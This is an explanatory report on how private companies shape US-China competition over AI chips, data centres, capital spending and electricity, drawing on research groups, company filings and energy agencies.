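# Private companies in great-power competition over AI compute, data and energy

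## Who is competing, and for what?

Great-power competition is rivalry between states strong enough to shift the global balance of power. They compete mostly by means short of war, such as armaments, trade, alliances and technology. The United States and China are the two that matter most today, and both governments treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a main field of their rivalry, but private companies own most of what they are competing over. These companies design the chips, run the data centres and build the AI systems to win customers from one another, while their governments try to use, restrain and protect them.

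### Models, training and inference

A model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters, which are set through training rather than by hand. To train a language model, the kind behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, a computer feeds it text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual one, and adjusts the parameters to make the prediction more accurate. It repeats this over trillions of words. Further rounds of training reward the model for giving answers that people rate highly and for completing tasks. Running the finished model for users is called inference. The parameters no longer change, but the computer must run a new round of calculations with them for every word the model produces.

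Both jobs need compute, the processing capacity of chips that carry out huge numbers of multiplications at once, and electricity to power and cool those chips. Training also needs data, such as text, code, images and recordings of people doing things. Inference uses data too, for instance when a model processes a firm's documents.

A developer pays for a training run once and for inference every time somebody uses the product, so a popular model is expensive to run. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research (which includes training), according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. Epoch had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. By OpenAI's own figures, its capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023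 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, enough to power roughly 1.5 million average American homes.

### The supply chain

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements, down to the helium that chip factories use, but seven stages are enough to follow the rivalry.

| Stage | Leading firms outside China | Leading Chinese firms |
|---|---|---|
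| Lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | SMEE |
| Chip fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) | SMIC |
| Memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | CXMT |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Broadcom, AMD, Amazon (US) | Huawei, Cambricon |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle (US) | Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent, ByteDance |
| Models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI (all US-owned) | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai |
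| Applications | Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI (US) | ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba |

A lithography machine uses light to print the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML sells lithography machines that use it. SMEE's machines print coarser patterns. Export controls keep ASML's best equipment out of China, so SMIC makes its most advanced chips on an older type of machine, exposing the same layer several times. This works but is slow and costly, and it ruins more chips. TSMC can buy ASML's best equipment, and it fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

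A processor can work only as fast as data reach it, so AI chips carry stacks of high-bandwidth memory right beside the processor. Joining the two requires a demanding process called advanced packaging. Epoch AI estimates that four American designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) took more than 90% by value of the world's supply of this memory, and of TSMC's main type of advanced packaging, in 2025. All three big memory makers have effectively sold out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* notes that some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines, including the ASML machines. China's CXMT remains two or three generations behind the big three.

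Nvidia designs chips and outsources their manufacturing. Stanford HAI estimates that its products supply over 60% of the world's AI compute, and most of the rest comes from chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* projects that Huawei, Nvidia's nearest Chinese counterpart, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The supply of high-bandwidth memory is a large constraint. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

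In China, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power, at least by the chips' stated specifications, after tighter American controls interrupted Nvidia's official sales. Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to power training, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*.

Cloud companies fill data centres with these chips and rent them out. The largest are the hyperscalers, a group that usually includes Meta, although Meta has no cloud business and uses its chips itself. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and a smaller specialist, CoreWeave. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, although Google is also its rival. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's xAI, now rents capacity to its rivals Anthropic and Google as well, a kind of arrangement that states at odds seldom have.

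The best American AI models are months ahead of the best Chinese ones. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan put the best Chinese models several months or more behind, and blamed export controls and a shortage of capital. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* in November, put the gap at six to nine months. The commercial gap is far wider. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

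Most people encounter AI models through applications such as chatbots, office programs, search engines, and the systems that pick the next video or advertisement. Users often don't notice that a model is involved. Google and Meta both attribute recent growth in their advertising businesses to AI.

The United States looks stronger if the AI supply chain is taken to run only from lithography to applications. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* adds raw materials and energy at one end and telecoms networks and devices at the other, and finds China strong in these areas, above all in critical minerals, magnets, batteries and the assembly of drones and robots. Rhodium also scores the United States together with its allies, which is necessary because there would be no American lead in chips without Dutch machines, Taiwanese factories and Korean memory. It judges that only China has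 a credible path to a high degree of self-sufficiency across the whole chain.

### How the world's compute is divided

Chips differ in computing capacity, so analysts convert them to a common unit. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates a chip's value in H100-equivalents by dividing the peak number of low-precision operations it can perform by the H100's figure.

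The best recent estimate of where compute is located comes from customs records, which are informative because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging. Epoch estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States, about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, and some 18% everywhere else. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share is higher, at about 18%, when measured by number of chips rather than computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models. The European Union had less than 5% of high-performance AI compute in 2025, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) in *The Compute Coalition*.

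An older Epoch AI count, from May 2025, is still cited. It put the United States' share of AI supercomputer performance at three-quarters and China's at 15%. These figures deserve less weight because the dataset behind them, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes, covered only an estimated 10–20% of the global total.

At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71% of the world's AI compute, and Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Adding the median would raise the Chinese share to roughly 9%, close to the figure from customs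 data.

Compute is located in one country and owned from another whenever a company builds or rents abroad. A Microsoft data centre in Ireland is Irish by location and American by ownership. If a Chinese firm rents Nvidia chips from a cloud company in Malaysia, that compute is not Chinese by either measure, even though the user is. In a dispute, the host government can inspect a data centre, cut off its power or seize it, while the owner's home government can order the company to turn a customer away. Liu and Turobov caution that neither location nor ownership proves government control.

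A third measure, use, gives the starkest comparison. In December 2025, Anthropic alone used about 1.19 million H100-equivalents and OpenAI about 1.74 million. All Chinese companies together owned roughly 1.16 million, again excluding smuggled and rented chips, according to an Epoch estimate quoted in the chip newsletter *Weekly*. The totals have since risen quickly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

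Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates about nine times. It is hard to be more precise than that range because the extent of China's smuggling and offshore rental is uncertain.

### Why companies own most of it

Governments, by contrast, controlled the development of nuclear weapons. The American government paid for and owned the Manhattan Project's plants, even those run by firms such as DuPont, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 reserved ownership of fissile material for the state. The Soviet and Chinese programmes belonged to the state from the start. Governments were also the only lawful buyers of the weapons.

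AI grew out of products that people and firms were already buying. Nvidia's processors began as graphics chips for video games, and the big cloud businesses grew out of online retail, search and business software. The same chips can train a model of military value or serve advertisements. Companies could therefore finance the build-out with revenue and investors' money, on a scale that public research budgets did not match. Germany, Japan and France once led in scientific supercomputing but now play marginal roles in AI computing. Epoch attributes this largely to the rise of the big technology companies.

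The word "private" needs qualifying for Chinese companies. State-backed funds hold large stakes in SMIC and CXMT, and the Communist Party can put pressure on any large firm. But Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek are not government ministries, and Epoch's category of Chinese-owned compute refers to companies based in China, which does not imply that the government owns the chips. A government in either country that wants more AI capacity has to buy it, subsidise it, regulate for it or compel somebody to provide it.

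### What companies want and what states want

A company needs revenue, and in a market that moves this fast it also needs market share, because customers pay for the next generation of models. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe a loop in which more compute produces stronger models, which bring in more customers and money and also provide better internal tools for building later models. A lab that cannot sustain this loop may not survive. This pressure would exist even if China had no AI industry, since OpenAI's most immediate rivals are a few miles away in California.

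States want security, economic growth and influence over other countries. AI is already used in war. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) reports that in February 2026 American planners used Anthropic's Claude and software from the data company Palantir to help select more than 1,000 targets in Iran within 24 hours. Späth argues that the United States and China are in a first-past-the-post contest for global primacy, whereas other states can get sufficient AI without building frontier models of their own. Rhodium thinks the belief that one side can lock in a lead produces bad strategy. Governments' aims depend a good deal on which of these views they hold.

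The aims of companies and states often coincide. A data centre at home gives the company computing capacity and gives the state investment and some control. A foreign customer brings the company revenue and gives the state another country that relies on American or Chinese technology.

Company and national interests diverge when a profitable transaction harms someone else. If Nvidia sells chips to a Chinese buyer, Nvidia gets the revenue, while any military harm falls on the United States and its allies. Cloud companies face a similar temptation because they earn rent whichever model their customers run. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that the infrastructure behind America's advantage also gives Chinese models a platform on which to spread. Interests also conflict over where to build data centres. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues'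 financial model, the United Arab Emirates ranks with the United States as the most attractive location because projects there start up quickest, yet they want democracies to host the build-out.

In China, too, the government's goals differ from those of some AI companies. Beijing's "AI+" programme aims to spread AI through the economy, with a target of over 70% penetration for AI devices, agents and applications by 2027. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai), told employees in July that the firm was still pursuing artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches the full range of human abilities. That goal takes a great deal of compute, and Chinese developers repeatedly say they are short of it. Such a lab would want the fastest chips available, including American ones, while its government is trying to end the whole industry's reliance on American chips.

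## How do companies compete for chips and data centres?

Companies have to arrange compute years before they can use it. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that an American data centre takes about two years to go from project approval to running its first chips, and roughly another year to reach full capacity. Chip factories also have little spare capacity. Companies therefore compete mostly through contracts for chips and buildings that do not exist yet.

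### From the factory to the data centre

The process starts at the chip factories, where a designer such as Nvidia reserves wafers and packaging from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory from one of the three big memory makers, based on what its customers have promised to buy. Those customers, mainly hyperscalers, sign purchase contracts long before delivery so that suppliers will hold capacity for them. According to 何, the Wall Street Journal calculated in August 2026 that nine American technology companies had made purchase commitments totalling $1.9 trillion. Such commitments normally stay off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers, so a company can promise to spend far more than it reports as debt.

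A company that needs a large number of chips can design its own, as Google has done with its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon with its Trainium chips. This avoids paying Nvidia's large profit margin and lets engineers fit the chip to the models the company runs most. But they have to adapt software first written for Nvidia's processors. The chips also still need TSMC's factories and Korean or American memory, so a company that relies less on Nvidia remains in the same queue for its other suppliers. Google now sells TPU systems to other companies.

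A hyperscaler can pay for a data centre itself or lease one from somebody who borrows to build it. Meta is leasing at its Hyperion project in Louisiana. According to 金融界's *9家科技巨头背后还有3万亿美元“隐藏账单”* (2026), Meta owns the site jointly with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital, which hold the majority share. Their joint venture sold about $27 billion of bonds to build it. Meta will rent the data centre from 2029, at first for four years, with options to stay for up to 20. If it leaves early, it must cover the bondholders' losses. Meta thinks this is unlikely, so it records no liability for it. It reports an initial lease commitment of about $12.3 billion, less than half the value of the bonds.

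Frontier labs mostly rent computing power through multi-year cloud contracts, and the cloud company uses the promised income to justify buying chips. Specialist clouds such as CoreWeave depend on these contracts more than the hyperscalers do because they have no advertising or software business. They borrow against a customer's contract, buy the chips with the loan, and repay it from the rent. Lenders worry that the customer may not last as long as the loan, so a richer company sometimes guarantees the payments. Alphabet, Google's parent, has taken on $98.5 billion of such obligations for data centres and power equipment that belong to other firms, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Google must make the payments if the tenants of those buildings fail to.

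Even the richest companies now raise money from outside. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter of 2026. Oracle, whose cash flow turned negative before the other big technology companies' did, plans to let suppliers finance some of its equipment and to ask customers to pay in advance. All these methods let the companies spend money now that they expect to earn from AI later.

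### What the American companies spend

Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets, which for these companies are mostly chips, servers and buildings. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent just over $210 billion on such assets in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The last column below shows free cash flow, which is the cash left from a company's operations after capital expenditure.

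| Company | Capital expenditure, Q3 2026 | Change on a year earlier | Guidance for 2026 | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | +118% | about $220bn | negative |
| Google | $51.4bn | +114% | $195–205bn | −$9.1bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | +30% | about $170bn | positive |
| Meta | $34.9bn | +80% | $135–145bn | −$2.1bn |
| Total | $210.2bn | +84% | $720–740bn | |

The companies' own reports support most of this. Alphabet's filing gives the same figures as Fitzgerald for Google's spending and commitments. 杨 (2026), in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*, takes the same $34.9 billion from Meta's results. Subtracting it from Meta's operating cash flow of $32.8 billion gives the reported shortfall. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, gave the $45.2 billion figure when the company presented its results, according to 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*. Amazon's figure is a little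 harder to compare with its $220 billion guidance, because Fitzgerald counts equipment that Amazon acquires through finance leases, while the guidance covers only cash spending.

The four companies had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, so meeting their guidance would take another $205–225 billion in the last three months of the year. Microsoft recently lowered its forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. All the companies that have commented on 2027 expect to spend more, and Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely.

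Future commitments are larger still. Bloomberg added up the commitments of Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle at the end of October and found $1.3 trillion of future lease payments and $1.9 trillion of other purchases, 何 reports. Alphabet alone accounts for over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, according to 金融界's *美股科技巨头加码“烧钱”！AI支出承诺超3万亿美元* (2026). Its purchase commitments rose from about $811 billion to $924 billion between June and September, an increase of more than twice its capital expenditure in the same months. Meta has committed over $800 billion, just under half of it for data centre leases that have not begun and run for up to 30 years.

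Some of this money has nothing to do with AI. The clearest case is Amazon, where $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion, or 65%, went to the cloud business, AWS. (Fitzgerald gives the share as over 73%, which does not match those amounts.) The other $27.6 billion went to the rest of the company, which runs warehouses and delivery vans. Bloomberg's count of long-term commitments includes consumer hardware at Meta and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon. Cloud companies also buy servers for ordinary websites and databases, and they do not publish a separate figure for AI.

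A year of such spending could buy 11 to 13 gigawatts of AI data centre capacity, about six times OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. This estimate assumes that the four companies spend $730 billion in 2026, the midpoint of their guidance, and that 35% of Amazon's $220 billion again goes to its other businesses, which leaves about $653 billion. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in August 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centre costs $50–60 billion, including about $35 billion for Nvidia's own products.

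The true figure could be lower, because some of the money goes to ordinary cloud servers, replacements for old equipment, or buildings that will open after 2026, and memory has become more expensive since Huang gave his estimate. It could also be higher. A company that leases its buildings pays upfront only for the equipment inside them, which makes up 70–80% of the capital cost of an AI data centre, so its capital expenditure buys 25–40% more capacity. Companies may also get more capacity for their money by using in-house chips.

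### What the Chinese companies spend

Chinese companies spend much less, and they have trouble getting chips even when they have the money. In February 2025 Alibaba pledged 380 billion yuan, then about $53 billion, for cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. It has since said it will spend more, but the original sum is only two-thirds of what Amazon spent in the third quarter of 2026. ByteDance, which created TikTok and is one of China's largest buyers of AI chips, planned about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion) of capital expenditure for 2026, according to a December 2025 report in the Financial Times, while Google now spends that much in six weeks.

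Tencent's case shows why comparing budgets can mislead. In November 2025 its managers said the company would spend less that year than planned because it could not get enough AI chips. American firms also wait for deliveries, but they are near the front of the queue at the world's best chip factories. Export controls prevent Chinese firms from having their most advanced AI chips made at TSMC and restrict what they can buy from Nvidia.

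The main domestic alternative is Huawei, which designs its Ascend chips and has SMIC make many of them. It sells them to other cloud companies and uses them in its own cloud. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 units of its leading chip, the 910C, in 2026. On paper, a 910C has roughly four-fifths of the computing capacity of an H100, so the plan comes to around 480,000 H100-equivalents. Broadcom shipped about four times that capacity in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Huawei makes other Ascend chips too, but a plan on this scale is consistent with Epoch AI's projection of how far Huawei trails Nvidia.

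Huawei's 910C has about a third of the capacity of a processor in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which went on sale in 2024. Huawei compensates by linking more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips and outperforms Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system by about two-thirds, but the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that it draws nearly four times the power. A country with plenty of electricity can manage the extra power use, but the design does not solve the shortage of chips, since each system needs more than five times as many.

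Alibaba also designs AI chips, through its subsidiary T-Head. In-house design helps Chinese companies less than it helps Google, because T-Head and Huawei both need advanced fabrication and high-bandwidth memory, which China lacks. Rhodium Group concludes that China's chances of matching American compute depend on building a complete domestic chip supply chain. Other ways of getting compute, such as smuggling chips and renting them abroad, could disappear the next time the US tightens its rules.

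These limits have affected what Chinese companies try to sell. Rhodium describes a strategy of offering cheap open-weight models, which anyone with enough compute can download and run, and of using AI in factories and devices. Foreign customers supply the compute to run open-weight models, so the developer can reach them without building data centres for them. This saves scarce chips, but the developer earns nothing when customers use its model.

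### Why nobody holds back

If every company ordered less, chips and memory would be cheaper and each company might keep about the same share of the market. No company can get that result alone. If Google cut its orders by half, TSMC and the memory makers would offer the capacity to Amazon or Microsoft, and customers who could not get computing time from Google would switch to them. Google would save money for a year and might spend several more trying to win the customers back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by spending, no matter what the others do, but all of them end up worse off than if they had all held back. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit their output, so the companies cannot easily agree to order less.

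Scarcity gives companies a reason to reserve chips before they know whether they will need them. A company that waits to see whether demand appears, as it could in an ordinary market, may find that its rivals have reserved the next two years of production. Reserving early keeps its options open and denies the capacity to others. These orders also make demand look stronger to manufacturers than it is.

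Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt American data centre and found that a one-year delay would reduce its value by about $543 million, or more than 5%. A three-month delay would cost $178 million. The owner loses rent while rents are high, and any money already spent on construction earns nothing. A lab also falls behind in the cycle of compute, models and revenue, which the financial model doesn't include.

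Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told analysts in October that it might be more convenient to spread the investment over 25 years, but that the opportunity did not allow it. A chief executive who wants to spend more has an incentive to say this. But Amazon's competitors are acting on the same belief, and that alone makes it risky for Amazon to invest more slowly.

The dilemma exists only if the companies are building more than customers will pay for. If demand is as strong as they think, building less would leave all of them worse off, as well as the customers they couldn't serve.

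### Are they spending too much?

One sign that the companies may be spending too much is their shrinking cash flow. The four companies' combined free cash flow over the past twelve months was $62 billion, down 70% from a year earlier, and in the third quarter only Microsoft's was positive. Alphabet's capital expenditure was 121% of its operating cash flow. The nine companies the Wall Street Journal examined had about $3 trillion of off-balance-sheet commitments, mostly for AI, which was roughly three times their existing leases and long-term borrowing and five times their capital expenditure of the previous year. If demand is weaker than expected, they can cut next year's budget but cannot easily cancel a 30-year lease.

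Companies replace AI chips and servers every three to six years, so a data centre has to earn back most of its cost soon after it opens. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that a 100-megawatt site brings in nearly $200 million a month at current prices, once it reaches full capacity. By Huang's figures, such a site costs $5–6 billion, which it would recover in two to two and a half years, before running costs. But each new data centre adds to the supply of computing time, which could bring the price down. If competition halved the price, recovery would take four to five years, by which time many of the chips would be due for replacement.

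A further worry is that sales are weaker evidence of demand when a supplier funds its customer or guarantees the customer's rent than when the customer pays out of profits. In January 2026 Microsoft said that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its backlog, which is contracted revenue it has not yet earned. At the time, OpenAI was spending far more than it earned and relied on investors to cover the difference. Alphabet's backlog of $568 billion includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture that Google partly owns.

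The argument against the claim that companies are overbuilding is that customers are buying nearly everything they build. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* reports that revenue from its Azure cloud rose 48% and its backlog grew 73% to $677 billion. In the same quarter, Google Cloud's revenue more than doubled to $30.7 billion and its operating income tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Amazon expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in each of the next two years. Overbuilding would probably leave chips idle and reduce cloud profits, and there is little sign of either so far.

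Microsoft has also tried to limit the risk. A year ago Hood told analysts that demand still exceeded supply, and that Microsoft bought chips to match the length of customers' contracts, according to CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings*. If a chip wears out at about the time its contract ends, Microsoft is not left with an expensive machine and no customer for it. About 75% of its capital expenditure now goes on such short-lived assets, up from 50% a year earlier, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). Matching chips to contracts would be little help, though, if a customer such as OpenAI could not pay.

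Meta has no cloud customers, so it must recover its spending through advertising and its own AI products. Meta (2026) reports that its operating income fell 37% in the quarter. Without a $9.9 billion legal settlement, operating income would have risen by about 11%, though costs would still have grown faster than revenue, at about 36% compared with 26%. Meta says that Muse, its new AI product, takes a great deal of compute to run, and expects to cut the cost of running it more than tenfold within a year. Meta's case for its spending relies more on forecasts than Google's or Microsoft's does.

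The companies do not appear to have overbuilt for the demand they face today. But many of their commitments run into the 2030s and beyond, and one very good quarter is weak evidence of what computing time will sell for then. A data centre's value depends heavily on its revenue. In Phillips-Robins and colleagues' model, 5% more revenue raises that value by about 8.5%, and a 5% shortfall would presumably lower it by about as much.

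### If the money ran out

A financing collapse would probably begin with the companies that depend on outside funding. If investors stopped funding a large lab, it might miss payments to its cloud providers, and a specialist cloud that had borrowed against the lab's contract could then default. Hyperscalers that had guaranteed other companies' rent would have to pay it just as their own cloud revenue fell. Google, Microsoft and Amazon have large profits from other businesses and would very likely survive, but they would buy far fewer chips.

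If AI companies went bankrupt, creditors or stronger rivals would take over their data centres, so the United States would keep them. Similarly, when telecoms companies went bankrupt after 2000, their fibre-optic cables stayed in the ground and later firms used them cheaply. But chips lose value faster than cables, and America's lead in compute depends on buying new chips every year. The wider economy would also suffer, because the largest technology companies spend the equivalent of about 2% of American GDP on compute. The US government might rescue companies it considered vital to security, and it could ask for considerable control in return.

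If Americans stopped buying chips, China would gain some time, but its own chip supply would not grow as a result. Lack of money is not limiting Huawei's chip production, and Nvidia could sell its unsold processors to China in quantity only if Washington allowed it, though Nvidia would have a stronger reason to ask. Chinese labs that rent compute abroad would benefit sooner, because rents would fall. Their open-weight models might also gain customers if American labs could no longer afford to sell access cheaply. Rhodium finds that high prices are already leading some American businesses to use such models for routine work.

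In a Chinese crash, some AI labs might fail, since companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai also need investors. But the chipmakers SMIC and CXMT have state-backed shareholders who aim to end China's dependence on foreign chips, and they would still have that aim after a bad year in the stock market. China's ability to make chips therefore depends less on investor confidence than America's ability to keep buying them, although it starts from a much lower level.

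## How do companies compete for electricity?

A data centre can't earn money until it has power, and in the United States arranging the power often takes longer than constructing the building. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in a November 2025 interview that he now had enough chips but lacked powered buildings to plug them into. Rhodium Group calls energy supply and transmission the core constraint on AI data centres outside China.

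The price of electricity matters much less to companies than how soon they can get it. Running one gigawatt continuously for a year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours, which costs about $526 million at $60 per megawatt-hour, near the bottom of what large industrial customers pay in Texas and Louisiana. A gigawatt of AI computing at full capacity earns about $24 billion a year at the rental prices Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume, so electricity costs roughly 2% of revenue. In their model, doubling the price of electricity lowers the value of a 100-megawatt American site by $441 million, while a one-year delay lowers it by $543 million. On those estimates, it is worth paying twice as much for electricity to get it a year sooner.

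### What a data centre needs before it can run

The grid must have enough generating capacity to serve a new site even when demand is highest. Transmission lines carry the electricity at high voltage, and transformers near the site lower the voltage. Before approving a connection, the grid operator simulates how the extra load would affect its lines and power plants, and works out which need upgrading.

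Inside the building, batteries and generators cover interruptions, and a cooling system removes the chips' heat. By 2027, a rack of AI servers the size of a large refrigerator could have the peak electricity demand of 65 households, according to *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects energy statistics. Air cannot easily carry away that much heat, so the newest sites pump liquid past the chips. Companies install the cooling along with the building, and it seldom determines when a site opens.

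Much of this work can happen at the same time, so the slowest item determines when it is all finished. The times below are approximate, especially for China, where comparable figures are scarce.

| Item | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre, including cooling | 1–2 years | 1–2 years |
| Gas or coal plant | about 5 years' wait for a large gas turbine | 2–3 years to build a coal plant |
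| Nuclear reactor | 10–11 years for the last two built | 5–7 years |
| Long transmission line | 4–8 years, sometimes far more | 2–3 years once construction starts |
| Large transformer | 2–3 years | probably less, as China is the largest producer |
| Grid connection | up to 7 years in northern Virginia | no reliable average |

Permitting accounts for much of the difference in transmission between the United States and China. The developers of SunZia, a line from New Mexico to Arizona, spent about 17 years on approvals before they began building in September 2023. China's State Grid started building a line of more than 2,200 kilometres from Hami to Chongqing the month before, and had it running by June 2025. The central government owns State Grid and also decides where many data centres should go. Since 2022 its "East Data, West Compute" programme has steered them towards inland provinces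 with plenty of coal, wind and sun.

American connection queues also contain many projects that nobody will build. In Texas, requests from large users, mostly data centres, rose from 63 gigawatts in December 2024 to over 230 gigawatts in January 2026. The state's highest demand ever was 85 gigawatts. Developers apply in several places and build wherever they get an answer first. The grid operator still has to study each application, so speculative applications delay the others. Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of power plants, storage and large users are stuck in such queues, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*.

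### How much electricity there is

The world's data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, equivalent to 55 gigawatts running continuously. The IEA estimates that this was 17% more than in 2024, and that consumption at AI-focused sites grew by 50%. It expected the total to reach 950 TWh in 2030. In its newest outlook, from November, the agency forecasts roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Reaching either total would require another 53 to 59 gigawatts of continuous supply.

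Spending on data centres has risen far faster than this forecast. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, explains that bottlenecks in energy and chip supply kept the agency's central projection close to its 2025 projection. Possible outcomes vary widely after 2030. The electricity needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold each year, but making a video or running an AI agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much electricity as a short text answer.

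China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and its output is growing faster.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Generation, 2025 | about 4,520 TWh | 10,575 TWh |
| Increase on 2024 | about 130 TWh | about 480 TWh |
| Capacity added, 2025 | 53 GW | about 540 GW |
| Expected growth in demand, 2026 | close to 2% | 5.5% |

The American total comes from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) and includes small rooftop solar systems. The increase is based on the 3% growth rate that S&P Global reports. The Chinese figures come from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026) or are calculated from its growth rates. The demand forecasts come from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026).

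China's increase in a single year was about as large as the total electricity consumption of the world's data centres. But the tenfold gap in new capacity exaggerates its advantage, because solar and wind made up about 430 of China's 540 gigawatts, and they produce far less over a year than they would running constantly at full capacity. Capacity figures also overstate how much electricity America's planned additions will generate. Developers there intend to add a record 86 gigawatts in 2026, of which solar, batteries and wind account for 93%, according to the EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). Batteries can store electricity at noon for use in the evening, but they do not generate any.

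A better sign of China's spare supply is how little it uses its coal and gas plants. Its thermal capacity grew 6.3% in 2025 while thermal output fell 0.7%, and the plants produced only about 47% of what they could have at full power. Each additional percentage point would supply about 15 gigawatts of continuous demand. China couldn't use all of this spare capacity, because it keeps some plants in reserve for hot evenings and windless weeks, and burning more coal would conflict with its climate targets.

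The United States has less room for new demand. Running the 11 to 13 gigawatts that its four largest spenders could buy in a year would take 96 to 114 TWh annually at full load, not far below the country's entire increase in generation in 2025. Actual demand would be smaller, since some of those sites are abroad and large data centres use on average about three-quarters of the capacity they reserve. But factories, air conditioners and electric cars also need more power.

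### How companies get power

Most data centres buy electricity from the local utility. A utility that builds a power plant for a customer who never arrives has to recover the cost from its other customers, so many utilities now ask for collateral, minimum payments lasting up to 20 years, and a fee for leaving early. In August 2025, Louisiana's regulators allowed the utility Entergy to build three gas plants for Meta's Hyperion data centre.

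Technology companies also sign power purchase agreements, in which they promise to buy a plant's output at an agreed price for many years. S&P Global reports that American agreements for zero-carbon electricity reached 29.5 gigawatts in 2025. An agreement helps a developer borrow money for a solar farm, but it does not usually move the buyer's data centre up the connection queue, because the electricity still travels over the same grid.

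A company can avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating its own electricity on site, usually with gas turbines. Elon Musk's xAI did this in Memphis, Tennessee, where it installed more than 400 megawatts of turbines in 2024 and 2025, then removed some once a 150-megawatt grid connection arrived. Turbines break down and need maintenance, so a site with no grid connection must install 30–70% more capacity than it uses. AI training also makes electricity demand jump suddenly. In one case, a block of servers went from 6 to 30 megawatts in a quarter of a second, far too fast for a turbine to follow, so operators add batteries.

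All this makes on-site power expensive. If turbines are available 85% of the time, it costs about $180–220 per megawatt-hour, at least three times the cheapest grid price. At $200, a gigawatt-year costs $1.75 billion, about 7% of the revenue estimated above, so a company that needs power quickly can afford it. But on-site power may not save time, because turbine makers can build only 50–60 gigawatts a year and already have years of orders. The IEA expects 15–27 gigawatts of on-site gas capacity at data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States.

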